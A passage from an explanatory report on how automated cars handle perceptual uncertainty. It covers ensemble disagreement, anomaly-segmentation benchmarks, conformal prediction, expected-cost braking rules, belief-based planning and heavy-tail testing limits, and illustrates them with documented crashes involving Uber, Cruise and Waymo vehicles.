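models that all answer 0.5: 1 − 1 = 0 bits

In the first group, four of the models give fairly confident but contradictory answers, which suggests that they need more training data. In the second, every model rates the possible answers about equally likely, so the car needs a better view. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a survey, describes this distinction as standard for detecting unfamiliar inputs and for active learning, in which engineers choose the most useful data to label next.

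The method depends on the models making different mistakes. If all five models give a probability of 0.001 that people are in the shelter, the mutual information is zero and the total uncertainty is about 0.01 bits, so there is no alarm. Such agreement is quite likely when the models have learned from the same photographs and the same pane of glass is in front of all of them. In one of the stop-sign simulations by Vassilev and colleagues, the weather was clear but the sign's colour, contrast and texture had been altered. The five detectors' average score fell from about 0.65 to 0.15 at roughly 32 metres, and the spread between their scores narrowed, so an alarm based on disagreement would have weakened just as detection failed.

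The formula can also count disagreement between models as uncertainty in the scene. Suppose four models are certain that the shelter is empty and the fifth gives a 10% chance that it isn't. The total uncertainty is 0.14 bits, of which 0.09 counts as aleatoric and only 0.05 as epistemic. The calculation therefore attributes about two thirds of the uncertainty to the scene, although four of the five models were certain. Christensen and colleagues show that this is a structural limit of small ensembles when most of the models are confident. Adding models reduces the problem but takes more computing.

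The researchers also tested the split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty on small photographs and handwritten digits, leaving some classes out of training. As the networks grew from 4 million to 41 million weights, the epistemic share of the uncertainty shrank to about 20%. The aleatoric part often identified the unfamiliar classes better than the epistemic part did, the reverse of what the theory predicts. Results might differ for street scenes, but current driving software does use large networks.

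*An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) cites two further problems. First, mutual information isn't highest at complete ignorance. It is about 0.28 bits when the models' predictions are spread evenly from 0 to 1, but a full bit when half the models predict 0 and half predict 1. Second, existing estimates of epistemic uncertainty perform near chance level once the data contain real ambiguity. This is a problem for automated driving because a useful alarm would have to work in ambiguous scenes.

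### Finding things that fit no known class

Out-of-distribution detection tests directly whether an input is unlike the training data. For driving, the usual form is anomaly segmentation, which scores every pixel and marks the regions that fit no known class, such as a sofa that has fallen off a lorry.

The simplest measure of uncertainty is 1 minus the network's highest softmax score, which assumes that no class will score high when the image shows something the network was never trained on, such as a sofa. PixOOD, one of the strongest recent methods, stores 1,000 typical examples of each known class in compressed form and flags any patch of the image that doesn't fit any class well. Many other methods use outlier exposure, in which engineers paste unrelated objects into street scenes and train the network to flag them. Shoeb and colleagues reasonably question whether such objects still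 count as unknown afterwards.

Two benchmarks have shaped this work. Fishyscapes has one part with objects pasted into street images (Static) and another with small obstacles on the road (Lost & Found). SegmentMeIfYouCan has an anomaly track and an obstacle track. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes* (2025) explains that the strange objects in the anomaly track were in the original photographs. The obstacle track has 327 test images, including some taken at night and in snow.

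Researchers usually report two percentages. Average precision summarises what share of the flagged pixels belong to an anomaly across all sensitivity settings, and higher is better. FPR95 is the false-positive rate, or the share of normal pixels wrongly flagged, when the method is set to catch 95% of the anomalous pixels, and lower is better.

| Benchmark | Early result (precision / FPR95) | Highest precision in recent comparisons (precision / FPR95) |
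|---|---|---|
| Fishyscapes Static | 26.8 / 23.3 (highest softmax score, 2017) | 98.0 / 0.04 (LARAD, 2026) |
| Fishyscapes Lost & Found | 40.3 / 10.4 (highest softmax score, 2017) | 93.6 / 0.54 (PixOOD, 2026) |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan anomalies | 49.1 / 40.8 (PEBAL, 2022) | 96.6 / 2.51 (LARAD, 2026) |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan obstacles | 15.7 / 16.6 (highest softmax score, 2017) | 95.3 / 0.07 (MultiShiftSeg, 2024) |

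The recent figures come from *LARAD* (2026), in which Mu, Chen and Xu compare their own method of that name with others. The early figures come from the same paper, from Shoeb and colleagues, and from *OoDDINO* (2025). The UEM method had the best precision among the 2025 entries on the anomaly track, at 95.6%. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports 92.8% on the same track for a method that does not retrain the underlying network.

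This is a large improvement, and Shoeb and colleagues already considered the benchmarks saturated in 2025. But the Bayesian methods contributed little to it. In their obstacle-track table, Monte Carlo dropout has a precision of 4.9% and a deep ensemble 1.1%, both well below the plain softmax score. Part of the gap may come from older underlying networks, since a simple score reached 42.7% when they tried it on a newer one. Adding outlier exposure to that newer network raised precision to 81.5% but made its segmentation of ordinary objects slightly worse.

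### How many false alarms an hour?

An FPR95 of 0.07% is a share of pixels, but a driver or passenger would care about the number of false alarms. A car with that score could still brake often for no reason.

In a camera image of 2048 by 1024 pixels, a road that fills a third of the frame covers about 700,000 pixels. At an FPR95 of 0.07%, the method wrongly flags an average of 490 of them per frame. That could mean a false patch 22 pixels square in every frame, or one large false obstacle in every hundredth frame and none in the rest. *Towards Real-Time PixOOD* (de Martino, Aromolo and colleagues, 2026) sets a target of 25 frames a second, which is 90,000 frames an hour. Over an hour, the same FPR95 could therefore mean a false patch in all 90,000 frames or a false obstacle in 900 of them. Those 900 frames could be separate flickers, which software can filter out by waiting for a second frame,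 or 36 false obstacles that each last a second.

To give a false alarm in no more than one frame an hour, the system would need a rate of at most 1 in 90,000. Neither FPR95 nor a set of 327 still images can show whether it achieves that.

The published scores also ignore most of each image, because the benchmarks score only the road, or the road and pavement, and leave out buildings, trees and sky. de Martino and colleagues tested a small version of PixOOD on the Lost and Found dataset, whose labels cover the entire image. When they scored only the usual area, precision was 87.5% and FPR95 was 1.8%. When they scored the whole image, precision fell to 0.2% and FPR95 rose to 70.5%, which means that at the setting needed to catch most of the obstacles, the method also flagged most of the normal scene.

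A car can reasonably ignore anomalies in the sky and search for them only in the drivable area, typically using a second network to mark out the road. But this mask would probably exclude a bus shelter beside the road, even though the planner might consider swerving there in an emergency. Searching the shelter as well would bring back some of the false alarms the mask was meant to remove.

Speed used to be another obstacle. The original PixOOD software managed about 4 frames a second on an embedded computer of the kind a car might carry, even with a smaller network and reduced images. de Martino and colleagues raised that to 75, well above their target. But they measured that speed on images reduced to 640 pixels across, and the 87.5% precision on full-size images. At the reduced size, they report accuracy only for railway scenes, where precision was 39.5%. LARAD runs at about 14 frames a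 second on a powerful desktop graphics card, which is too slow to meet the same target.

### Ordinary people in an ordinary place

Anomaly detectors have a more basic limitation, because nothing at the bus shelter is anomalous. People, glass, benches and metal frames are all familiar, and a bus stop is where one would expect people to stand. So a method that looks for strange objects could work perfectly and flag nothing.

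Mu and colleagues designed LARAD to address a related weakness. They argue that existing detectors depend on unfamiliar textures and therefore miss familiar objects in the wrong place, such as a traffic cone or a rubbish bin in the driving lane. They built more than 6,000 training images by moving objects from the background of street scenes onto the road. Adding these images raised precision on the RoadAnomaly benchmark from 92.1% to 94.1%. However, the method addresses misplaced objects, and the crowd at the shelter is a familiar object in its expected place that the system sees badly. LARAD also raises false alarms, including for a carriage and some distant mountains.

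The opposite failure occurs when an object is unfamiliar but the network gives it a high score for a known class. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network trained only to tell trucks from cars. The network learns features that separate the two, but its training doesn't require it to learn what distinguishes either from a dog. If a dog shares some of the truck features, the network may confidently classify it as a truck.

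Distance from the training data doesn't necessarily lower the score, either. A network might score objects on a single feature x, with a logit of 2x for "truck" and 0 for "car". If the trucks in the training data have x near 1, they score about 0.88 for "truck". An object with x = 5 is far from anything in the data but scores 0.99995.

Measuring an image's distance from the training data is also unreliable, because the distance depends on the same learned features. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then used a standard distance measure to pick out pictures of dogs. A random dog picture ranked as more unfamiliar than a random picture from the known classes with probability 0.537, where guessing would give 0.5. In larger tests, they gave a simple classifier labelled examples of both familiar and unfamiliar images, which no real system would have. It still couldn't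 cleanly separate the harder sets using the networks' internal features, so those features lacked some of the information needed to tell the images apart.

They conclude that the approach is misdirected and that ensembles, outlier exposure and larger models don't fix it. Given the scores in the table, that conclusion is too strong for small obstacles on the road. But those scores may partly reflect how simple the task is. Shoeb and colleagues point out that once the road is marked out, the network only has to separate foreground from background. Asphalt looks much the same everywhere, so a network can learn to flag whatever isn't asphalt. This is useful for avoiding lost cargo, but it is far from a general ability to recognise when perception is unreliable.

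### Error rates with a guarantee

Conformal prediction can be used even when the system's confidence scores are poor. It uses labelled test cases to work out how far to trust the scores. The system then returns a set of answers instead of one, with a guarantee on how often the set contains the right answer.

Suppose engineers want the right answer included at least 99% of the time. They collect 999 labelled views of pavement, some occupied and some empty, that were not used in training. For each view, they compute 1 minus the network's score for the correct answer, which is large when the network was badly wrong. They sort the results and take the 990th smallest, because 990 is 99% of 999 + 1. If that value is 0.97, the system must from then on keep every answer with a score of at least 0.03.

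At the shelter, the network might give "empty" a score of 0.96 and "occupied" 0.04. An ordinary detector with a cut-off of 0.5 would report the shelter as empty and miss the people. The conformal system returns both answers, which indicates to the planner that either could be true. The guarantee holds for any network, however bad its calibration. With a worse network, though, the system returns both answers more often, which would make the car very slow if it happened at every second bus stop.

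The guarantee depends on the new scene resembling the calibration scenes, as if all were drawn at random from the same pool. Guo and colleagues make a similar assumption for their repairs to calibration. A first snowfall, a new city or a new shelter design can break the assumption, and the system would keep returning sets with no sign that the 99% no longer applied. The 99% is also an average, so the permitted 1% of errors could all occur at crowded shelters, as in the earlier calibration example.

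Engineers can deal with the averaging problem by calibrating on occupied shelters alone. The method then limits how often the system wrongly rules out people at an occupied shelter. To limit that error to a rate of α, engineers need at least 1/α − 1 examples, which means 99 occupied shelters for one error in 100, or 999 for one in 1,000. The examples have to be separate scenes, not successive frames from one drive past one shelter. Engineers also have to identify shelters as a special case beforehand.

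If the network gives some crowded shelters scores close to zero, the cut-off also falls close to zero, and the system will return "could be occupied" for almost every shelter, including empty ones. That may be good enough for this hazard, because avoiding every shelter rarely restricts where a car can drive.

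## How does a doubtful perception become a wrong manoeuvre?

Even a good estimate of uncertainty is useless unless it reaches the planner. The planner then has to turn "there may be people there" into steering and braking, and it can react too strongly or too weakly.

### Weighing the outcomes

Goodall's formula multiplies the severity of each possible outcome of a path by its probability, then adds up the results. He illustrates it with an automated car on a two-lane bridge when an oncoming bus veers into its lane. The car can swerve off the bridge, which guarantees a severe crash. It can hit the bus head-on, which he treats as a moderate crash. Or it can try to squeeze past on the right, which works if the bus corrects its course and causes a severe crash if it doesn't.

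He gives no numbers, but suppose a severe crash counts as 100 and a moderate one as 30. Leaving the bridge then scores 100 for harm and the head-on crash 30. If there is a 20% chance that the bus will correct its course, squeezing past scores 0.8 × 100, or 80, and the car should take the head-on crash. Squeezing past becomes the best option if that chance is above 70%, so the choice depends on a guess about what the bus driver will do in the next second.

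Goodall regards working out the possible outcomes and their probabilities as the hardest part technically. Judging severity is the hardest part morally, because someone has to rank deaths, injuries and vehicle damage on a single scale. A human driver does that on the spot, if at all, whereas the car relies on logic that a programmer wrote months or years earlier.

For a simple choice between braking and driving on, the formula reduces to one inequality. Let p be the chance that people are in the way, H the cost of hitting them and B the cost of braking for nothing. The car should brake when:

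p · H > (1 − p) · B

which is the same as:

p > B / (B + H)

With H at 1,000 and B at 1, the formula gives a threshold of about one in a thousand, as in the shelter example. We can also use it to work out from a threshold how bad one error is assumed to be relative to the other. If a car brakes only when p is above 0.5, the assumption is that a needless stop is as bad as hitting a crowd.

The inequality assumes that braking prevents all the harm. If late braking prevents only a tenth of it, the left side becomes p × 0.1 × H and the threshold rises to about 1%. So even when the car can't stop in time, braking is still worth it if there is a serious chance that a person is there.

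### How a cut-off hides the doubt

The planner can apply this rule only if the perception system passes p on. At the shelter, a cut-off of 0.5 removed every box, including one that scored 0.45. If that score is used as p, driving into the shelter has an expected cost of 450 and stopping has an expected cost of 0.55. But the planner receives an empty list, so it calculates a cost of zero for driving in and 1 for stopping.

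In effect, the cut-off determines whether the car brakes, without taking into account the consequences of a mistake. A score of 0.45 matters a great deal if the box is in the car's path and hardly at all if it is on the far side of a wall, but the detector applies the same cut-off to both. Engineers discard low-scoring boxes because a detector can propose hundreds of boxes per frame, most of them worthless, and the prediction software would otherwise have to forecast a path for each.

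Class labels lose information in the same way. Suppose the scores for an object are 0.4 for pedestrian, 0.35 for bicycle and 0.25 for vehicle. If the software passes on only the top label, the planner receives "pedestrian" with no sign that the other two were close. A slightly different frame could produce "bicycle" and a very different forecast.

### Why not brake for everything?

Lowering the cut-off to 0.001 would match the rule, but it would make the car unbearable to ride in. Even with perfectly calibrated scores, 999 of every 1,000 stops made at a score of 0.001 would be needless. The rule allows this because, under its weighting, driving into one crowd is as bad as 1,000 needless stops.

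Scores that low are also hard to trust because checking them takes so many labelled cases. If 0.001 means a one-in-a-thousand chance that a person is there, engineers would need about 10,000 labelled cases with that score to find ten real people.

Repeated checks also make a false alarm more likely. Suppose a harmless poster has a 1% chance per frame of scoring above the cut-off, and the car has it in view for five seconds, or 50 frames. If the frames were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%. A car that passed ten such posters per mile would brake for about four of them. Requiring three frames in a row above the cut-off would remove most of these alarms, but it would also delay every genuine stop by at least two frames, during which a car at 30 mph travels nearly 3 metres.

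These figures are invented, but drivers do complain about the problem, which they call phantom braking. NHTSA sent Tesla a letter in May 2022 after receiving 758 such complaints about the Model 3 and Model Y, according to IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, a 2023 article by a former senior safety adviser at the agency. This count doesn't give a rate per mile, and these were cars with driver assistance, not robotaxis.

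The same article describes a crash in which braking was the dangerous choice. In June 2022, a Cruise robotaxi began a left turn across oncoming traffic, and its path was clear enough to finish the turn. Halfway through, its software predicted that an oncoming Toyota Prius would turn, although the Prius was going too fast to do so. The robotaxi braked and stopped in the middle of the junction, and the Prius hit it, injuring people in both cars.

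B, the harm done by a needless stop, therefore depends on where the car is. If B is 1 on an empty street and 100 in the middle of a junction, the threshold for stopping rises from 0.1% on the street to about 9% in the junction, so no single cut-off in the perception system can suit both places.

### Uber in Tempe, March 2018

The best-documented case of a planner losing information it needed is the crash that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a wide road at night, away from any crosswalk, when an Uber test car hit her. The operator in the driver's seat was supposed to watch the road but was distracted by her phone.

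The sensors detected Herzberg in plenty of time. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the official report by US transport accident investigators, lists how the software interpreted her:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
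| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Uber's software based each forecast on the object's class and its earlier positions. It predicted, for example, that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. But whenever the class changed, the software discarded the earlier positions. It also assigned no goal to objects labelled "other" and treated them as stationary. The software therefore repeatedly treated a woman walking steadily across the road as either a stationary object or a vehicle travelling up the next lane, neither of which was in the car's way.

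The software never labelled her a pedestrian. If it had done so consistently, it could have predicted from her speed that she would cross, but the NTSB found that the design did not account for jaywalkers.

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the planner chose a path around the pedestrian to the right. By 1.2 seconds that path was no longer possible, and the software recognised an emergency but did nothing for one second. Uber had added this pause, which it called "action suppression", because it was concerned that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. During the pause, the system was meant to check the hazard or the operator was meant to take over, but the system did not alert the operator when the pause began.

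When the second was up, even the hardest braking the system allowed could no longer prevent a collision. The system was designed to slow gently and sound a warning in such cases, because it was not permitted to brake hard only to soften an impact. By then 0.2 seconds were left, and the car was travelling at 39 mph just before it hit her.

Braking during the missing second would not have prevented the collision under Uber's limits on how hard the car could brake and how quickly the braking could build up. The recorded speeds put the car roughly 22 metres from Herzberg when the emergency began, so braking at once would have reduced the impact speed only to about 35 mph. At 2.6 seconds before impact, the car was about 50 metres away and could have stopped in about 42. The system had been tracking her for three seconds by then, and a forecast that kept her earlier positions could have shown her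 walking towards the car's lane.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash and Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor. It concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. Volvo's emergency braking might also have helped, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritise between their commands.

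According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber changed its software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changed. Uber also removed action suppression, allowed hard braking to soften an unavoidable impact, let braking build up four times as fast and left Volvo's emergency braking on. With the faster build-up, braking from 22 metres would have reduced the impact speed to about 23 mph.

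Uber replayed the crash data through the new software and reported that it would have recognised a pedestrian 88 metres away and started to brake more than four seconds before the original time of impact. The simulation was Uber's own and included other software changes, so it doesn't show which fix mattered. Uber also said that removing the pause had not increased false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph, on a one-mile loop.

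### A bus that hid its own front

On 23 March 2023, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco ran into the back of an articulated bus, which has two sections joined by a flexible connection. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the car's sensors detected both sections as the bus pulled out from a stop ahead, but the rear section hid the front one as the bus moved into the robotaxi's lane. The software kept estimating the hidden section's motion and assumed that it was still moving forward, pulling the rear section along with it.

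The bus was in fact slowing down. The robotaxi braked too late and hit it at about 10 mph, according to The Robot Report. Nobody was hurt.

Tracking objects that go out of sight is normally a good idea, since a child who walks behind a parked van is still there. But here the software gave more weight to an assumption about the hidden half of the bus than to the visible half, which was slowing down directly in front of the car. IEEE Spectrum gives a different explanation, that the software predicted the position of the back of the bus from the dimensions of an ordinary one and rejected correct lidar data. Cruise's filing mentions neither the use of ordinary bus dimensions nor the rejected data. In both accounts, the planner acted on a prediction that the sensors could have corrected.

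Cruise had introduced the fault with a software release on 12 January. It updated all 300 affected cars two days after the crash and said that the same scenario would not recur.

### A pickup facing the wrong way

On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards, with the pickup angled across a traffic lane and the centre turn lane. A Waymo hit the pickup. The tow truck didn't stop, and a few minutes later a second Waymo hit the same pickup. Neither Waymo had passengers and nobody was injured, according to Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024).

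The cars detected the pickup but predicted its path incorrectly, which Waymo attributes to a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the pickup and the tow truck. The company doesn't say where the software predicted the pickup would go. A likely explanation is that the software gave too much weight to the way the pickup was facing, which is usually a good clue to where a vehicle will go next, although a towed vehicle follows the tow truck.

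The second collision is more worrying because robotaxis running the same software are likely to repeat a mistake in the same situation, whereas a second human driver might have interpreted the odd sight differently or been luckier. Waymo started installing a fix nine days later and finished on 12 January 2024. It filed a formal recall the following month, covering up to 444 vehicles, according to *Waymo issues recall after two self driving cars hit the same truck*.

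### Pulling over after hitting a pedestrian

The Cruise robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 had steered right and braked hard before it hit her. Its actions after the impact were a separate error, which Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (November 2023) describes.

After a collision, Cruise's software either kept the car in place or pulled it over out of traffic, depending on who else was involved, how severe the impact seemed and where on the car it had occurred. The software wrongly classified this collision as a side impact, so it made the car pull over, which dragged the woman forward.

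Pulling over is sensible after a scrape with another car, because a stationary robotaxi blocks the lane and may cause a second crash. But, as at the bus shelter, one mistake is far more harmful than the other. Suppose we rate the harm of needlessly blocking a lane at 10 and of dragging someone at 1,000. The car should then stay where it is if the chance that a person is in front of it or underneath is above 1 in 101. A pedestrian had been directly in front of the car a moment earlier, so any reasonable estimate would have been far higher, but the label "side impact" excluded the possibility that anyone was there.

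Cruise's update made the car remain stationary in such a case. The company paused its driverless fleet on 26 October and recalled the software on 950 vehicles. It estimated that, without a fix, a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 to 100 million miles. For comparison, Goodall's figures for American traffic in 2009 work out at one vehicle involved in a fatal crash per 65 million miles. A risk of serious injury is not a death, but the two rates suggest how much a single rare defect can matter when automated cars are judged against human drivers.

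### Planning for several readings at once

In Tempe, the planner received one label at a time and acted as though it were true. A planner can instead consider several interpretations and choose an action that is acceptable under all the plausible ones. The standard mathematical framework for this is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP).

A POMDP starts with a list of possible states of the world, such as "the pedestrian will cross" and "the pedestrian will wait". The car can't observe the state directly, so the planner stores a probability for each one, and together these probabilities form its belief. After each action a and new observation o, it updates the belief b:

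new b(s′) ∝ P(o | s′, a) · Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) · b(s)

The sum predicts how the world may have changed since the last observation. The first factor then raises the probability of states that fit the new observation and lowers that of the others. The symbol ∝ means that the planner rescales the results to add up to 1. The planner then chooses the action with the lowest expected cost over the next several steps, allowing for what it may learn during them.

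A one-off braking rule lacks that last part. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the shelter contains people, with the same costs as before. The expected cost is 10 for driving in and 0.99 for stopping. The car could also slow down, at a cost of 0.05, and decide after a second look that is right 99% of the time.

If the second look indicates people, the chance that they are there rises to 50% and the car stops. If it indicates an empty shelter, the chance falls to about 1 in 9,800 and the car may drive in. The expected loss from this plan is 0.16, about a sixth of that from stopping outright. It consists of 0.05 for slowing, about 0.01 for needless stops and 0.1 for missing people on both looks. The gain is smaller if the car looks through the same pane of glass both times.

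Exact planning of this kind quickly becomes impossible. With four possible actions and five kinds of observation, each step multiplies the number of futures by 20. Five steps give 3.2 million futures, and ten give about 10 trillion. The number of states also grows quickly, since ten pedestrians who may each cross or wait make 1,024 combinations. Practical planners therefore consider a handful of manoeuvres and sample a small share of the futures.

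A planner that rules out no interpretation may also hesitate. If someone stands still at the kerb, the estimated chance that they will cross may stay just above the threshold for waiting in each new frame, so the car keeps waiting. Engineers can raise the penalty for waiting, but if it is high, the car will sometimes go when it shouldn't.

A belief planner is also limited by its list of states. In Tempe, it would have needed "a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk" on that list, a case Uber's engineers hadn't provided for.

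### Hypotheses in plain language

*DriveMind* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system meant to avoid a fixed list of states. A vision-language model, a network that takes in images and text and produces text, writes out four interpretations of the scene. One might be that a cyclist near the crosswalk is about to cross. Each interpretation has a weight, and the weights start out equal.

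At each update, the model rewrites every hypothesis in light of the new camera image. It then rates from 1 to 10 how well each one fits, and the software rescales that rating to a score s between 0 and 1. The new weight is:

new weight ∝ old weight · exp(s / β)

A smaller β makes the weights react more strongly to differences in score. With β at 0.25 (an illustrative value), two hypotheses that start with equal weights and score 0.9 and 0.4 end up with weights of 0.88 and 0.12. If one hypothesis dominates, the software redraws the set of hypotheses according to their weights, and the model replaces near-duplicates with different interpretations. A second network turns the weighted mixture into a path.

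In one example, the car has to turn left with a cyclist near the crosswalk. The weights shift from an even split to 0.78 for slowing down and 0.22 for stopping.

Shi and colleagues tested the system on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short simulated routes. Its driving score, which combines the share of the route completed with penalties for collisions and other infractions, was 81.4, compared with 68.5 for the same system using a single interpretation. It completed 54% of routes without any infraction, up from 41%. The driving score improved most where the car had to work out what others intended, by about 20 points both at junctions without signals and in encounters with oncoming traffic.

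These results support the idea, but the car is still far from safe. The success rate rose from 20% to only 30% in pedestrian-crossing scenarios, and fell from 12% to 4% at junctions with traffic lights. Part of the overall gain may also come from which options the system started with, rather than from keeping several hypotheses. The version with two hypotheses scored only 70.0, but it started with just "go straight" and "stop". The version with four added "slow down" and "change lane", and having "slow down" from the start could account for much of the difference.

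The benchmark's efficiency score, which reflects how well the car keeps up with traffic, fell from 134.8 to 114.8. Shi and colleagues don't discuss the drop, but more hesitant driving would be an obvious explanation. In a second benchmark, which uses recorded drives where other traffic can't react to the car, the gain was much smaller, from 78.2 to 81.0, and three earlier systems scored higher.

DriveMind also doesn't apply the expected-cost rule. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the weights are relative support, not calibrated probabilities, so they can't be compared with a threshold of one in a thousand. The path-planning network receives a weighted average of the hypotheses, with no separate term for severity. A hypothesis that people are in the shelter, with a weight of 0.01, would contribute 1% of that average, however serious hitting them would be.

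The weights can also become overconfident, as an occupancy grid can. A second update with the same two scores would push the leading hypothesis from 0.88 to 0.98, even if the new image added no information. Because the same model generates and scores the hypotheses, anything it cannot make out in the image can distort both steps.

Computation is more manageable than in an exact POMDP. On a workstation graphics card, updating two hypotheses took 74 milliseconds, four took 120, and six took 166. Updating four hypotheses and then planning the path took 177 milliseconds, too slow for a car that replans ten times a second. The designers therefore run the two processes separately, refreshing the path about ten times a second but the hypotheses only about twice a second.

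That delay causes some of the reported failures. If a hidden road user suddenly appears between two updates, the car may plan its path from outdated hypotheses, and at 30 mph it travels nearly 7 metres in the half second before the next update. Failures also occur in dense traffic and when something blocks the view for a long time. Adding the same method to other driving models produced unstable results.

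## Why can the right response not be written down for every event?

In Tempe, Uber's software had no provision for a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk. Engineers can add a missing case once they know about it, but there are three arguments that they can't produce a complete list of events and correct responses. The first is that rules need judgement to apply, the second is that ordinary things combine in too many ways to list, and the third is that rare events are too numerous to meet in testing. The third argument is the strongest, but its strength depends on a quantity that nobody has published.

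### A branch across the road

Goodall borrows an example from the philosopher Patrick Lin. A tree branch blocks a car's lane, and a double yellow line separates that lane from oncoming traffic. If nothing is coming, a reasonable person crosses the line and drives around the branch. A car programmed to follow the law would wait until somebody cleared the branch away.

Goodall argues that even with a rule allowing the car to cross the line to pass an obstruction when it is safe, a computer would need definitions of "obstruction" and "safe", and its perception system is never completely certain of anything. The definition of "obstruction" would have to include the branch but not an empty plastic bag. It would also have to exclude a queue at a red light, even though the queue blocks the lane more completely than the branch does. Otherwise, the car would overtake the queue on the wrong side of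 the road.

"Safe" is just as hard to define. If passing the branch takes six seconds, an oncoming car covers about 80 metres in that time at 30 mph and about 134 metres at 50 mph. Where a bend limits the view to 100 metres, passing is safe if oncoming cars keep to 30 mph but dangerous if one is doing 50. The rule would have to specify what oncoming speed to assume, how confident the perception system must be that the road is empty, and whether the car should accept more risk after waiting ten minutes.

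Even a rule that sounds right can go wrong when a machine applies it literally. The first of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics forbids a robot to harm humans. Goodall points out that a car following this law might not brake before a collision, because hard braking would give its passengers whiplash.

Road signs need interpretation too. Koopman compares two scenes that each contain a stop sign, a pole and a person with a hand on the pole. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop, let the person cross if they want to, and then go. If the person is a construction worker holding the pole, the car must wait until the worker turns the sign to "slow". A crossing guard's paddle means stop only when the guard holds it out, not when it hangs loosely at the guard's side.

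The law leaves some of this judgement to the driver on purpose. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) discusses the duty of care, the legal principle that people must take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. What counts as reasonable follows social norms, which change over time, and courts clarify it as they rule on individual accidents. In a set of slides, Koopman (2024) lists this kind of rule interpretation among the tasks that a human driver is no longer there to do.

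This is a good argument against a car that treats the traffic code as a list of commands. Ullrich and colleagues similarly conclude that decision-making has to move away from "if this, then that" rules. But someone might still be able to write the right response down in another form. A planner that weighs expected penalties can give crossing the line one penalty and waiting another that grows by the minute. It would eventually drive around the branch without any definition of an obstruction, although someone would still have to choose the penalties. Goodall himself accepts that enough laws, written so that computers could understand them, would solve the problem. Whether anyone could write enough of them depends on how many situations there are.

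### Combinations of ordinary things

The stop-sign scenes are difficult because of how pedestrians, poles and stop signs combine, even though any respectable training set includes all three. Local routines add more combinations. Koopman's examples include families walking to worship on a Friday evening, and students running across a busy road from their bus a few minutes before lectures start.

*From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026) combines 21 driving behaviours with the operating conditions to produce families of test scenarios, each with criteria for passing or failing. Suppose the conditions consist of 20 features that are each present or absent, such as rain, a low sun or a parked van. These features combine in about a million ways, which makes about 22 million scenarios across the 21 behaviours. If each simulated test takes one minute, 1,000 computers could run them all in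 about 15 days. With 40 features, the same computers would need about 44,000 years.

That count exaggerates the problem, because a failure rarely depends on all 40 features at once. The failure at the bus shelter might depend on only four: a crowd, a glass panel, a shallow viewing angle and something up the street for the glass to reflect. There are about 1.46 million ways to choose four of the 40 features and make each one present or absent, and a single test scene covers 91,390 of them. For any one driving behaviour, 300 scenes with randomly chosen features would have a better than 99% chance of covering every such combination.

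Listing the features is harder. Someone has to think of "viewing angle to the glass" before a test can vary it, and an angle isn't simply present or absent. Koopman (2018) notes in *Software Risk and Autonomy* that both simulation and test tracks only test things that people have thought of.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also warn that developers can end up tuning a car to the known test scenarios, so that it passes those but fails similar ones.

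### Rare events and the heavy tail

Koopman defines an edge case as anything missing from the training data or under-represented in it, whether or not people find it rare. For example, someone in shorts is an edge case for a system trained only in winter. Many edge cases are rare, though, and they form a long or heavy tail, which is a very large number of event types that are each very rare but together common enough to matter.

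The size of the tail determines whether testing can deal with it. In one imaginary world, there are 1,000 types of dangerous surprise, and each occurs once per million miles on average. In another, there are 100,000 types, and each occurs once per 100 million miles. A car meets one surprise per 1,000 miles in both worlds, so its early test results would look the same.

If surprises occur at random, the share of types that a fleet has met at least once after m miles is:

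share seen = 1 − exp(−m / r)

Here r is the average number of miles between events of one type. Suppose the fleet drives 10 million miles, and engineers then perfectly fix how the cars handle every type of event the fleet encountered, without side effects.

| | 1,000 types, each once per million miles | 100,000 types, each once per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| Miles per surprise at the start | 1,000 | 1,000 |
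| Types seen after 10 million miles | 99.995% | 9.5% |
| Miles per surprise after the fixes | about 22 million | about 1,105 |
| Miles needed to see 95% of types | 3 million | 300 million |

Fixing the surprises found in test driving removes almost all the danger if there are few types of surprise, but very little if there are many rare ones. This argument comes from Koopman's 2018 paper *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling*. His summary, *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), concludes that a heavy tail could make it impossible to reach acceptable safety by driving, failing and fixing. In a talk the same year, Koopman gave an example with one surprise per million miles and a billion miles of testing. If there are 100 types of surprise, the fleet meets each about ten times. If there are 100,000, it meets about 1% of them, and fixing those raises the distance between surprises only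 from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

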